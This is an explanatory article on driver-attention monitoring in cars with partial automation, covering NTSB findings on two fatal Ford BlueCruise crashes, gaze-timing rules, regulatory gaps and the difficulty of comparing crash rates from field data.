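Many carmakers now use a camera to track the driver's gaze, which is a more direct measure of attention than force on the wheel. The NTSB's investigation of two 2024 crashes shows that this method also depends on what engineers count as attention. In the crashes, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode, hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people.

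In San Antonio, the camera recorded the driver's gaze for the last five seconds. He looked at the car's central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He spent four of the five seconds looking away from the road, but the system gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back at the road for 0.2, watching the road 4% of the time without a warning.

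Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter test. Cars with its top ratings must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A car that met this rule would detect the imaginary driver's inattention after little more than ten seconds. But the rule might not have saved anyone in San Antonio, because the driver had received warnings 29 and eight seconds before the crash and still went back to the screen.

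In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone, but the camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. Investigators had another person sit in the same model of car and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. This test needed only one volunteer and a parked car, so Ford could have found the fault before release.

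The NTSB considered Ford's BlueCruise an improvement on systems that measure only steering force, and two US organisations that rate driver assistance had scored it favourably. Ford said there were no findings of quality defects in BlueCruise, according to Particle News' *NTSB faults driver overreliance and Ford BlueCruise lapses*. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the same crashes could still have happened with Ford's updated version, Shepardson reported for Reuters in March 2026.

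### Rules and open investigations in late 2026

The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warn drivers sooner. NHTSA presented early results of its research in November 2025 but has not set requirements. That year it also dropped a plan to consider making cars record more data about partial automation.

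NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that responds to traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires a driver to supervise it. One investigation concerns traffic violations and covers 2.9 million cars. As part of it, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks whether the system warns drivers adequately. Another investigation concerns poor visibility and covers 3.2 million cars. In 2024, Tesla changed FSD's low-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA has asked for every study that supported the change. Drivers' responses need to be measured again after such a change.

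In September 2026, a member of Congress urged the government to act on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026 (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026). The videos suggest that some drivers can still evade the monitoring. But because people film and share unusual events, the videos don't show how common this is or whether it has become more common since the recall.

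### The limits of field data

The public seldom has a good denominator for calculating incident rates for driver assistance. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that Ford's customers passed 1 billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026. Ford had reported 35 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA by the end of 2025. Dividing the miles by the incidents would give a meaningless rate of one incident per 29 million miles, because the figures cover different periods and some of the incidents did not involve hands-free driving. Ford also doesn't hear about every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

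Tesla reported 2,439 incidents in the same database, about 85% of the total, largely because its cars send crash data automatically. A manufacturer that collects less data can therefore look safer. Tesla's data are also incomplete, because they mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

Even with complete counts, the type of road can distort a comparison. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on city streets, whether or not the assistance is on. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of other miles are on motorways, the rates are 1.3 and 3.1 crashes per million miles. The system appears more than twice as safe, although it prevented no crashes. This is one reason to ask for the underlying data when a company publishes such a ratio, as senators did according to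 Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

A fairer method is to compare similar cars with and without the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, did this for Nissan and BMW models that already had collision warnings and similar aids. According to the NTSB, the institute found that adding Level 2 assistance did not lower crash rates, after allowing for other differences. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

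Privacy limits what manufacturers can learn about drivers' attention. A cabin camera records the faces of drivers and passengers, and NHTSA's questions to Tesla indicate that not every car shares its images. If careful drivers are more willing to share, the data will overstate how attentive drivers are. Manufacturers could reduce the intrusion by processing images inside the car and sending only totals, such as seconds spent looking away per hour. Investigators would then have no images to check the totals against, and the totals from the Philadelphia camera would have shown perfect attention.

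Crash data also become available only after the harm is done. A manufacturer doesn't have to wait for crashes, because the assumption usually fails many times before anyone gets hurt. Before the fatal crash of a Tesla in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes on Autopilot. A limit, set before release, on how often hands could go undetected across all cars could have prompted action earlier. The limit would still need testing with people, because drivers can learn to nudge the wheel at each warning without looking up from their phones.
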